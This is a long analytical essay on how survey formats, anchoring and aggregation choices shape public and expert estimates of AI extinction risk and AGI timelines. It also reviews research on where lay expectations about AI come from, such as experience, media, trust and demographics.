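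The examples could matter because they are low numbers seen just before an estimate, like the 10 on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. They may also have taught people what a rare event looks like in numbers. Someone who learns that death by lightning is a 1 in 300,000 event could reasonably revise a careless 5 percent downward.

There is some evidence that awkward decimals don't fully explain the difference. In the percentage format, the graduates' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000. So they could write very small numbers when they thought an event very unlikely, yet they still gave 2 percent for 2100. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes weather forecasting experiments in which switching between frequencies and probabilities changed people's decisions only slightly. The participants were reading forecasts, not making them,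 and the events were much less unusual than extinction, but it would be surprising if the unit alone accounted for nearly six orders of magnitude.

Some of the drop may come from confusion. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers who compare a 1 in 500 chance with a 1 in 700 chance may take the larger denominator for the larger risk. A graduate who made this mistake would have entered a large number for X to express serious worry, and the Institute would have recorded a tiny risk.

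Commenters on the Institute's announcement proposed an experiment to separate the explanations. Some people would see rare events in percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for death by lightning, and others would see common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a die landing on five. If rare examples lower the estimates in both units, the examples are responsible, and if "1 in X" lowers them even after common examples such as coins and dice, the unit is responsible. The commenters disagreed about the likely result. One thought that odds make people think of improbable things, and another thought that "1 in a thousand" sounds more alarming than 0.1 percent.

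### Are the experts anchored too?

AI researchers' 5 percent and the tournament specialists' 3 percent both came from questions that asked for a percentage. One commenter asked whether the famous statistic might have been 1 in 50,000 under a different format. The tournament's participants had another reason to answer near 5 percent, because four of the seven earlier estimates in their briefing were exactly 5 percent.

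An employee of the Institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the format probably affected experts less than the public, because most of the specialists had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent in probability than educated members of the public. The employee also admitted that the size of the effect in the public survey had surprised everyone at the Institute.

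The tournament's raw forecasts support part of this reply. The highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate, so neither the percentage format nor the list of fives kept superforecasters in a narrow band. The 29 AI specialists' estimates varied less, and all but two were between roughly 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. But their median for extinction was 0.02 percent by 2030, 1.1 percent by 2050 and 3 percent by 2100. Their answers for 2030 show that they could express small numbers in this format, so difficulty doing so doesn't explain the 3 percent.

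The list of earlier estimates is harder to dismiss as an influence. It may have mattered most for the 2100 question, where the specialists had the least evidence. Their forecasts cluster where they would if the list had pulled them toward 5 percent, but they would also cluster there if the specialists already shared a view. The Institute gave everyone the same list, so there is no comparison group that didn't see it.

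Grace and colleagues, whose survey produced the 5 percent, accept that the effect seen in the graduates might apply "at some scale" to their respondents. They think a drastic fall in the estimates is unlikely, because the median was 9 percent among researchers who had thought a lot about the question and 5 percent among those who had thought about it little. As they point out, though, some people think a lot about AI risk because it already worries them. The researchers who had thought little about it are also the ones most like the graduates. Their expertise in machine learning gives them practice with statistics but not with estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

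Experts' estimates seem very unlikely to fall by a factor of 750,000. A tenfold drop is much easier to imagine, and it would still matter, because it would lower the researchers' estimate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, close to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

Grace's team could test this without much difficulty, because it already gives random subsets of researchers different versions of its questions. It could ask one subset for a percentage, another for "1 in X", and a third for "1 in X" after examples of rare events. A fourth could see a list of earlier estimates before answering. Asking everyone again a few weeks later, without examples or lists, would show whether any differences reflected lasting changes of belief or numerical anchoring that wore off. If the subsets' medians stayed within a factor of two or three of each other, the 5 percent estimate would be much more believable.

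### Getting better answers about rare events

The Forecasting Research Institute treated this as a research problem soon after the tournament. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, notes that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once prompted to think about it. Asking about a tiny probability may therefore inflate people's estimates of it. If so, a survey that asks only about extinction will get higher estimates than people would otherwise hold, whatever unit it uses.

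The Institute planned to check whether top forecasters, given good incentives, contradict themselves about very small probabilities, and to test their accuracy in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. It was also testing comparisons, in which people say whether a risk is higher or lower than something familiar, like a lightning strike. Comparisons are attractive because they require no decimals, but Tversky and Kahneman used the same kind of question to produce anchoring with their wheel. Researchers would need to start some people with a coin toss and others with lightning, and trust the answers only if both groups gave similar estimates.

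A reader of the plan suggested first asking for the order of magnitude, for instance whether the chance lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, then narrowing it down. The reader also suggested showing people what their answers imply. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction from any engineered or natural disease at 1 percent and from natural pandemics at 0.8 percent would learn that they had attributed 80 percent of the risk to natural pandemics, and could change either number.

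Medical experts have had the same trouble. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus from specialists. They first marked their answers on a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1, but they were uncomfortable with the scale, and when they put several marks on one line they seemed to space them to look nice. The researchers then asked them to imagine a hundred patients with particular characteristics, which the specialists found very hard or impossible because the cancer is so uncommon in the Netherlands. Frequencies are supposed to make probabilities more concrete, but they can't do that when nobody has seen enough cases, and there are no cases of human extinction.

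### Asking for a date or asking for a chance

Timeline estimates also have a format problem, though they don't involve tiny probabilities. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents fixed-probability questions, such as how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become 50 percent likely. The other half got fixed-date questions, such as how likely it was within 20 years. A person with a settled belief has one probability curve, which rises from 0 toward 100 percent over time. Answers in either format are points on that curve, so they should match.

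They don't. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median raw answers:

| Years after the 2023 survey | Researchers who supplied dates | Researchers who supplied probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | not asked |
| 10 | about 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | about 77% | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | not asked |

The "about" figures are straight-line estimates between the points that researchers gave. Researchers who supplied dates reached an even chance at 20 years, and those who supplied probabilities reached it at 40. When Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves, the two groups reached it at 17 and 34 years. Their published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight, and they say they don't know which is more accurate.

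One possible cause is the pull toward fifty-fifty that Tversky and Kahneman proposed for people giving odds on a fixed value. That would explain why the 40-year figure is 50 percent rather than 77, but not the 10-year figure, which is farther from fifty-fifty in the fixed-date format. Another possibility is that asking "how many years until it is 50 percent likely?" suggests that it will become likely at some point, while a fixed date allows a doubter to write 0. Some researchers who had to supply dates wrote "never" or "infinity", so the format didn't stop determined skeptics, but it may have influenced less committed ones. This doesn't fully explain the gap either, because it also appears among the researchers with the shortest timelines.

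Even with a single set of beliefs, the headline year depends on how someone combines them. Suppose there are only three researchers, with these beliefs:

| Researcher | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% |
| B | 50% | 70% |
| C | 0% | 10% |

If a survey reports the median of their fifty-fifty dates, the result is B's 20 years. If it averages their probabilities, the result is 40 percent at 20 years and 57 percent at 40, passing 50 percent after about 32 years. The two timelines differ by about 12 years, though they come from the same three people. C's near-zero probabilities lower the average and so delay the date it reaches 50 percent, while the median would be the same for any date C gave that was later than B's.

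Grace and colleagues average the curves. Adamczewski takes the median, with very little confidence that this is better, and also pools the answers about tasks with those about occupations. This gives a 50 percent chance by 2073, whereas the same survey has produced dates of 2047 for tasks alone and 2116 for occupations alone.

The 69-year gap between tasks and occupations may be partly due to the questions that came before. Researchers who got the occupations version had just estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. But the gap could have other causes. Only the tasks version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and some respondents may have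 thought that automating an occupation required employers to adopt the technology. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause.

The earlier date gets most of the attention. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that reported a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the date for tasks (2047), one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations (2116). Someone who learns about expert timelines from the literature will probably see only the earlier date.

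### Small changes to the extinction question

Researchers' extinction estimates look steady across the three wordings that Grace and colleagues tried, compared with the graduates' answers. The medians differed by at most a factor of two, and 41 to 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the wording. On the fourth question, about long-run outcomes in general, 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes.

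This is somewhat reassuring, but all four questions asked for percentages and none gave examples of rare events. Their agreement shows that rewording the questions made little difference, but rewording isn't what changed the graduates' answers.

The steadiness is also slightly suspicious, because adding a 100-year limit to the question left the median at 5 percent. That makes sense if researchers think nearly all the danger falls within a century, but it would also happen if 5 percent were a stock answer.

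### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

Survey answers can also mislead when researchers report them as answers to a different question. LEAP asked what percentage of its own panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid AI progress as the scenario "best matching" the actual level of progress. The average expert said 23 percent for rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute announced this as a 23 percent chance of a rapid scenario in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and does years of research in days.

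In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Effective Altruism Forum, November 2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected to the words "best matching", among other things. The panel has only three scenarios to choose from, so "rapid" includes any world closer to the rapid description than to the moderate one, even if AI in that world writes mediocre novels. The chance that the full rapid scenario happens must therefore be lower than the chance that it is the best match. One of the LEAP report's authors agreed that the results should carry this qualification.

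The other objection is that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If a forecaster expects Joe Biden to win 55 percent of the vote, his chance of winning the election might be 90 percent. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how much the two could differ.

Take a panelist who thinks that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. If it happens, the panelist expects 85 percent of the panel to say so in 2030, and if it doesn't, 20 percent will say so anyway. LEAP scores answers by their squared error, so the best answer is the average share:

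0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20 = 35 percent

For a panelist who believes rapid progress has a 23 percent chance, the right answer is 35 percent. Under the same assumptions, a panelist who answers 23 percent thinks the chance is only about 5 percent. This example shows how much the interpretation matters, but it is not an estimate of what the experts believed.

Probably few panelists did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, and most of that described the scenarios. One superforecaster later said they had misread it, and titotal notes that the report's text and footnote described two different questions, neither of which was the one the panel saw. So the 23 percent probably combines some panelists' own probabilities of rapid progress with others' predictions of a vote.

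The Institute asked in this way because anyone can count the panel's votes, but nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", since people in 2030 may disagree about whether it happened. The researchers also argued that a whole panel's judgment is more trustworthy than any single member's, and that one question out of 18 had no large effect on their findings. Those are fair points, but titotal's suggestion to ask people directly for their own probability, and then add a question about the panel that can be scored, seems better.

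By December 2, 2025, the Institute had corrected its report and announcement to state that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will say AI progress most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

Bouchard's remaining complaint was that even the slow scenario was very ambitious, with AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots making coffee. With no option for stagnation, the list might suggest that a lot of progress was the minimum. The LEAP author replied that "best matching" covers slower worlds too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. On software, the task lengths METR has measured since then fit the panel's view better than Bouchard's. But the general worry about a fixed list of options remains. The Institute has said it is building tests of framing into LEAP.

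### Boxes, lists and fifty-fifty

Many surveys have people choose from a few ranges or phrases instead of giving an exact number. These questions are easier to answer, but they can hide changes in opinion. Grace's team asked researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 how likely it is that AI could set off an explosion of technological progress, and each time the median answer was in the 41–60 percent range. The typical researcher's estimate could have risen from 42 to 59 percent without changing that result, so expectations may be less firmly anchored than they look.

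Questions that let people type any number, by contrast, pick up a lot of noise. They also attract the answer 50, which often means "I have no idea" rather than "this is as likely as a coin toss". If a tenth of a sample write 50 because they have no idea and everyone else averages 5 percent, the overall mean is 9.5 percent, almost double the average of the others. The median barely changes as long as these people are few. If they make up 30 percent of the sample, though, the median becomes the 71st percentile of everyone else's answers, which in a skewed distribution can be several times higher than the median of those answers. Some of the AI researchers who gave exactly 50 percent for machine intelligence within 40 years may have meant that they didn't know.

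Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) addresses another choice, whether to ask people to name risks from memory or to rate risks on a list. A list reminds people of dangers they wouldn't have thought of. That makes it useful for learning what they think once prompted, but misleading about what is already on their minds.

Public concern about AI looks different depending on whether a poll asks people to choose among risks or asks about AI directly. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4 percent picked AI and 42 percent picked nuclear war. Yet in YouGov's polling that year, 46 percent said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. People can think other causes of extinction are much more likely and still say they are concerned about AI when asked.

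In a Rethink Priorities poll that asked Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction, the median answer was about 15 percent, but the most common answer was about 1 percent. A newspaper could accurately report either figure, and the two would leave readers with very different impressions. The median is also about seven times the 2 percent given by graduates surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, so two surveys aren't necessarily comparable just because both ask for a percentage. The samples and the surrounding questions differed, and either could explain the gap.

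The public sounds calmer when the answer options are words rather than numbers. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 66 percent of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was "not at all likely", and 46 percent said the same about the next fifty. The median answer to the fifty-year question was therefore just above the lowest option.

### Comparisons that hold up

The absolute estimates are the least trustworthy part of these surveys. Differences between them are safer to rely on when the question format stays the same. Grace's team repeated two extinction questions word for word in 2022 and 2023. The medians were 5 and 10 percent both times, and the means moved by about a percentage point. Over the same period, the year in which researchers expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence came forward by 13 years. Any biases in the questions were present in both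 waves, so they can't easily explain why the dates moved and the risk estimates didn't. The change in dates is large even compared with the effect of question format. In 2023, even the half of respondents asked about fixed dates, who give later answers, put the even chance 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

Rankings of risks stay fairly stable across question formats. When the graduates answered in percentages, their estimate for AI was two-fifths of their estimate for all causes (2% against 5%). When they answered in odds, it was half (1 in 30 million against 1 in 15 million). The estimates were far lower in odds, but AI's share changed little. Americans also rank nuclear war above AI whether they pick one cause or rate their concern about each. Rankings are comparable only if each question lists the same risks, since a risk left off the list can't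 be ranked.

Gaps between groups that answered identical questions are also good evidence, provided that the format affects both groups about equally. That assumption could be wrong. One commenter imagined a case in which switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' 0.38 percent a thousandfold and the AI specialists' 3 percent ten-thousandfold. Their estimates would then be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, and the eightfold gap would be gone. Nothing suggests that this would happen, and the specialists' considered views make it unlikely, but only an experiment with both groups could rule it out.

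The comparison between the public and the experts on extinction is the least reliable. The graduates' answer of 2 percent fell between those of the superforecasters and the specialists, which made the public look moderate. The graduates' answer in odds, 1 in 30 million, would be far below both groups unless the experts' answers fell nearly as much when given in odds.

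## Where do lay expectations about AI come from?

Nobody has lived through the arrival of AGI, so people base their expectations on other things: the AI tools they have used, their feelings about the technology, news and films, and the views of people they trust. Most of the research on these sources is correlational, and it explains people's level of worry much better than the dates and probabilities they give.

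### What people have lived through

The best evidence that experience shapes expectations is about inflation. Malmendier and Nagel (2016), in *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, argue that people forecasting inflation give too much weight to the inflation they have lived through relative to earlier inflation. A 25-year-old has lived through fewer years than a 70-year-old, so a surprising year changes their forecast more.

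In the model, people adjust their estimate every quarter by a share of the latest surprise. Economists call that share the gain. It works like a learning rate, and it shrinks with age:

gain = θ ÷ age in quarters

Malmendier and Nagel estimate the constant θ from survey answers, and a value above 1 means that recent years count for more than early ones. If θ is 3, a 30-year-old (120 quarters) has a gain of 0.025 and a 60-year-old has a gain of 0.0125. If inflation is then 8 points higher than both expected, in the simplest version of the model the younger person raises their estimate of normal inflation by 0.2 points that quarter and the older person by 0.1. After several years of similar surprises, their estimates can be far apart.

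Something like this happened in the United States in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when people under 40 expected several percentage points more inflation than people over 60, who had also lived through the low inflation of the 1950s and 1960s. Malmendier and Nagel found this gap in 57 years of answers to a consumer survey. It narrowed slowly and didn't close until the 1990s. News that reached everybody can't explain a difference between age groups at the same moment. Nobody can assign birth years at random, but it is hard to think of a cause other than the difference in experience that would open the gap and then close it.

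Applying this to AI takes some care, since nobody has a lifetime of data on AGI, but older people do have a lifetime of predictions that didn't come true. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* includes a comment from someone who remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and who pointed out that 39 years had passed. Another respondent couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably and concluded that dangerous AI wasn't close.

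Both were learning from experience. That works well for inflation, where people get new data every quarter, but badly for an event that can happen only once. It would also anchor expectations strongly, because every uneventful year seems to confirm the belief that nothing will happen. With the gain above, a 60-year-old who is surprised closes only about 5 percent of the gap between what they expected and what they observed in a year.

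The model also predicts that young people will react most to surprises. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans became less positive about AI in 2026, young adults most of all, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that their concern is still rising. These findings fit the prediction only loosely, because young adults have more reason to worry about finding a first job, and a 20-year-old has had access to chatbots for as long as a 60-year-old.

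### Does using AI change what people expect?

People who use AI a lot tend to like it. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which covers more than 10,000 Americans, found highly positive opinions among the most frequent users, a fairly small group. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public who used generative AI more were less likely to think that AI systems with experiences of their own would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without them.

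But people who already like AI are presumably quicker to start using it. Following the same people over time would help show whether liking AI or using it comes first. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues surveyed an American sample six times between September 2024 and July 2025, and are still analyzing the results.

An experiment avoids the problem by assigning people to use AI or not. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts, and gave them three office tasks in July 2023: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complicated passage. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Then everyone answered questions about AI.

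Using ChatGPT had no overall effect on how likely people thought they were to lose their job over the next five years, either to a machine or to someone better with technology. The researchers had predicted that it would make people more afraid for their jobs. The ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that it poses a serious threat to humanity or that the government should limit some forms of it.

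This is the best evidence that using AI causes people to worry less about it, though it has several limits. Participants answered in the same session, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week. Agreeing that AI is "a serious threat to humanity" is closer to expressing concern than to estimating a probability. The overall result on jobs also combines different results for women and men. Fear of losing a job to someone with better technological skills was lower among women in the ChatGPT group than in the group without it (7 percent versus 13 percent), but higher among men (10 percent versus 8 percent). University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* adds that few workplaces had built AI into their work in mid-2023, and that people may feel more at risk as companies do so.

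People may not learn much about AI's effects on society from personal experience. Phoenix Center's *Substance or Spectacle?* analyzes a Pew survey in which nearly three in four workers were concerned about what AI would do to workers generally, but only one in three had the same concern about themselves. Concern about other people's jobs therefore has to come from something other than experience in one's own. Many people also don't know when they are using AI, so they can't learn from those encounters. Nearly 80 percent of the experts in Pew's research thought that Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27 percent of the public said that they did.

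### Dread, liking and trust

Long before chatbots, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues tried to find out why some dangers frighten people more than others that kill just as many. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes how they had people rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, how well science understands it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

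Then they looked for characteristics that rose and fell together, and repeatedly found the same three groupings. The first, "dread risk", roughly means a danger that feels uncontrollable and catastrophic. The second, "unknown risk", roughly means one that is new and poorly understood. The third was the number of people exposed.

Runaway AI would probably score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, although it wasn't among the 30. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that people chose to use the internet and smartphones but often can't tell whether they are dealing with AI. In a 1999 Pew poll, 62 percent liked the idea of having so much information available online.

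Dread explains why someone can be very worried about a danger they think unlikely, as many Americans seem to be. It doesn't explain why they think it unlikely or why they expect it when they do. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain the worry either, since concern has risen while more people have used AI each year.

The affect heuristic is the more specific idea that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their overall feeling about it. People who like a technology therefore see it as safer and more useful than people who dislike it do. In the classic test, people who are told only that a technology is risky then rate its benefits lower, which they would have no reason to do if they judged risks and benefits separately. Hearing about benefits likewise makes a technology seem safer. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two large studies that replicated the finding.

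People might reach these judgments by reasoning rather than by feeling. Someone who hears that a machine is dangerous could infer that its makers are careless, and therefore that it won't work well. Experiments of this kind show that information about risk changes judgments of benefit, but not that feelings cause the change.

The ChatGPT experiment looks like an unintended test of the affect heuristic on AI. People learn almost nothing about whether AI threatens humanity by using it to improve an email, yet those who had just used ChatGPT for office work were less likely to believe that it does. Most of them rated the tool as useful, so their good feeling about it may well have influenced their view of the risk. But Haslberger and colleagues didn't measure feelings, and some participants may instead have concluded from ChatGPT's answers that it was too limited to threaten anyone.

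The Swedish survey offers some evidence against the idea that one overall feeling produces every answer. The group that Fors Connolly and colleagues call ambivalents mostly expected mass unemployment and uncontrollable superintelligence, but 81 percent of them also expected major medical advances, not far below the 96 percent of optimists who did. Answers about living standards fit the heuristic better, with 60 percent of optimists expecting a major improvement compared with 30 percent of ambivalents.

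People in a German survey thought many AI developments likely even though they rated them as risky and not very useful, so wishful thinking can't explain much of what they expected. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used the 71 short scenarios from Aachen to study what makes people judge an AI development good or bad. Across the scenarios, perceived risk and perceived benefit explained 96.4 percent of the variation in overall judgments, and perceived likelihood added nothing. The 96.4 percent is less impressive than it looks, because averaging over many people removes most of the noise, and asking whether something is "useful" is nearly the same as asking whether it is "positive".

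Trust matters because most people can't check claims about AI and have to judge the people making them. Brauner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which familiarity and trust were associated with lower perceived risk from AI built for specific tasks, and privacy concerns with higher perceived risk. These are only correlations, but distrust would help explain why some beliefs don't change, because someone who thinks AI companies and researchers are unreliable should give their forecasts little weight.

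### News, films and expert warnings

Yam also told Wiblin that a notable share of people who answered Pew's questions in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She thinks films prepared people to fear AI before they had any contact with it, which didn't happen with earlier digital technology. She couldn't remember a feature film about a sinister smartphone, for example.

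Films may plausibly shape what people believe about AI, but mentioning a film doesn't show that it caused the belief. *The Terminator* may just be the quickest way to describe a worry that came from somewhere else. Skeptics bring up films too. About ten of the 342 people whose objections Rethink Priorities analyzed dismissed fears about AI as science fiction. And since *The Terminator* came out in 1984, it can't explain why concern has grown in the past few years. Old films could explain why the same picture of a machine uprising keeps coming to mind.

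Some researchers have studied news coverage instead, and Brauner and colleagues summarize several of their studies. Fast and Horvitz analyzed three decades of *New York Times* coverage of AI and found it more positive than negative overall, with growing worry about loss of control in the later years. Sanguinetti and Palomo built an index of "AI anxiety" from newspaper headlines before and after the launch of ChatGPT, and found that coverage increased and became more negative, especially in regional papers. Both studies measure what newspapers printed, not what readers came to believe, and the launch of ChatGPT could easily have affected headlines and readers' beliefs separately.

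Comparing countries provides a little more evidence. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, Chinese newspapers portrayed it as unthreatening more often than American ones did, according to a comparison of 57 articles. In another study that Brauner and colleagues describe, Chinese people who used more media saw more benefits in AI but not more or fewer risks, and the media had less influence on those to whom AI mattered personally. The researchers suspected that government control of the media played a part. But China and the United States differ in many other ways that could affect opinion, including how fast people's incomes have been growing.

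Expert warnings reach most people through the news. Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman argue that experts' public statements amplified public concern about existential risk. In this account, a well-known scientist says that AI could end humanity, journalists report it because the claim is alarming and the speaker is famous, other experts respond, and people who had never considered the idea form an opinion about it. This explains how people came to worry about a disaster that has not happened.

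It is hard to tell how much amplifying expert warnings affects the public, because experts tend to issue them when AI has just improved, and the improvement could alarm people by itself. Amplification also seems to affect concern more than expectations. In 2023, 59 percent of Americans agreed with an expert statement about extinction from AI, but only 4 percent picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. People may have learned from experts what to say when a pollster raises the subject, without coming to expect extinction from AI.

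News coverage changes every week, so it seems unlikely to anchor beliefs. A figure or story that keeps appearing, as the 5 percent estimate has, could anchor them. Measuring how much any of this changes what people believe requires information experiments.

### Cues from leaders and from people like oneself

Someone who doesn't have time to study a technical issue like AI can copy the view of a politician they trust, which political scientists call following a cue. This can divide the public only once leaders on each side say different things, which may be why AI was slow to become a partisan subject. As recently as July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) described AI as not polarized, though Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

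Ideology doesn't move opinion about AI in one consistent direction, which counts against the idea that conservatives are wary of it by temperament. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, more conservative people saw more risk in driverless cars and in AI that makes medical diagnoses. The relationship was modest (standardized coefficients of 0.22 and 0.14), and for AI in general it was too weak to detect. But in YouGov's polling, liberals are now more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, though the two groups didn't differ in 2023.

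Party cues could explain the change, since President Trump has publicly dismissed warnings that AI threatens human existence. The change could also come from a difference in the questions, because a conservative might distrust a machine that makes decisions about their own body and still dismiss talk of extinction. Polls that only compare the parties can't distinguish these explanations, but an experiment could, by showing people the same claim about AI with a randomly chosen politician's name attached.

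A person who takes their cue on AI from a party leader has no reason to change their view when a new model comes out, but may change it overnight if the leader's view changes. Their survey answers would look firmly anchored for years and then shift abruptly.

The data don't support the idea that people also take cues from those who resemble them. Most of the best-known people warning about rogue AI are men, so if the idea were right, women should take less notice of these warnings than men do. But *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* compared men and women on nine kinds of anxiety, and women scored slightly higher on fear of a machine revolt (3.10 against 2.95). With nine comparisons in one sample, a difference that small could be due to chance, but the results show no sign that women are less afraid. Men scored slightly higher on anxiety about losing their jobs to AI.

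### Gender, age, education and knowledge

In the United States and Canada, women are more skeptical of AI than men. A team including Beatrice Magistro of Northeastern University surveyed about 3,000 people in November 2023 and asked them to rate on a ten-point scale whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. NDTV's *Why Women Are More Wary Of Artificial Intelligence Than Men* gives the averages as 4.38 for men and 4.87 for women, both below the middle of the scale.

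Magistro's team found two explanations (Northeastern Global News, 2026). Women were more risk-averse in general, as measured by questions about lotteries, and more exposed to possible harms such as losing their jobs. The team also varied the odds that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. As the odds got worse, women's support for companies adopting AI fell faster than men's.

That last result is experimental, so it is good evidence that men and women react differently to the same odds. But the participants had been told the odds. Risk aversion makes a given chance of harm feel worse, but doesn't obviously make the harm seem more likely.

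The Swedish results fit this reading. Men were more likely than women to be ambivalent rather than optimistic, which reverses the usual pattern, and gender had no detectable relationship with when people expected any of the six developments to happen. Men and women could easily make similar forecasts and feel differently about them.

Education was the strongest predictor of outlook in the Swedish data. People with some education after secondary school had 2.56 times the odds of being optimists rather than skeptics, and 1.69 times the odds of being optimists rather than ambivalents. Fors Connolly and colleagues suggest that people with less education may doubt that the benefits will reach them, which seems reasonable, though the survey had no question about this. People who felt informed about AI had 2.78 times the odds of being optimists rather than skeptics, but self-rated knowledge didn't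 clearly distinguish optimists from ambivalents. So people who felt informed were more likely to expect AI to have large effects, but not clearly more likely to expect those effects to be good.

None of these traits strongly predicts the dates people expect. Age had the strongest link, with a correlation of 0.19, which accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation. Among Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, older people expected it somewhat sooner. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) similarly concludes that Americans' feelings about AI and their engagement with it matter more than demographics.

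The dates people gave were much more closely correlated with each other. Swedes who expected AI to match people at every job soon also tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence soon (a correlation of 0.70), which isn't surprising because the two are similar. But the dates for superintelligence and medical breakthroughs also had a correlation of 0.42, even though the first would be a disaster and nearly everybody hopes for the second.

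A person's timelines may come from a general sense of how fast AI is moving, which they apply to good and bad developments alike. If so, one surprising advance could bring all their dates forward. Some respondents may also have ticked the same box each time to get through the survey, which would also produce correlated timelines. Asking about something unrelated to AI, such as the date of a Mars landing, would help distinguish these explanations.

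Traits that rarely change, such as gender and schooling, can explain why a gap between groups lasts for years, but not why the whole public becomes more worried.

### Why people disagreed with the extinction statement

Another way to find out where beliefs come from is to ask. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities put it to 1,101 Americans from an online panel and asked them to explain their answers. Two researchers sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one comment could count toward several:

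| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common objection is that other problems, such as climate change or nuclear war, should come first, which someone can believe while also thinking AI has a real chance of killing everyone. Several people objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war. Of the 342 objectors, 23.4 percent wrote that AI wouldn't cause extinction, which is about 7 percent of the 1,101 people surveyed. Others surely believed this without writing it down, but it would be a mistake to assume that everyone who rejects the statement thinks extinction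 is impossible.

Younger objectors were more likely than older ones to say that other priorities matter more (43.3 versus 27.8 percent), and they often meant climate change. Older objectors were somewhat more likely to deny that AI would cause extinction. Rethink Priorities found these differences in an exploratory analysis of a small sample that wasn't nationally representative, and recommends confirming them in a larger one.

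The people who trusted in human control mostly reasoned that a machine does what someone programs it to do. Others thought AI would need emotions or consciousness to be dangerous. If a person's estimate of the risk is low because of these beliefs about how AI works, correcting the beliefs should raise the estimate.

But people often don't know why they believe what they believe. Rethink Priorities warns that the stated reasons may be rationalizations people came up with when surveyed, and that someone may have several reasons, so answering one leaves the others in place. A person who feels AI is harmless, or who has never heard a friend worry about it, might write "we can always switch it off" because that sounds like a reason.

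If Rethink Priorities could find the people who said "not yet" again, it could check whether they had given their real reasons for not worrying. One of them wrote in 2023 that AI was only taking information and rewriting it, and that it might deserve concern in a few years. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. People who gave their real reason should be more worried now, while those who were rationalizing would probably give a new reason.

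## Do people revise their expectations when told something new?

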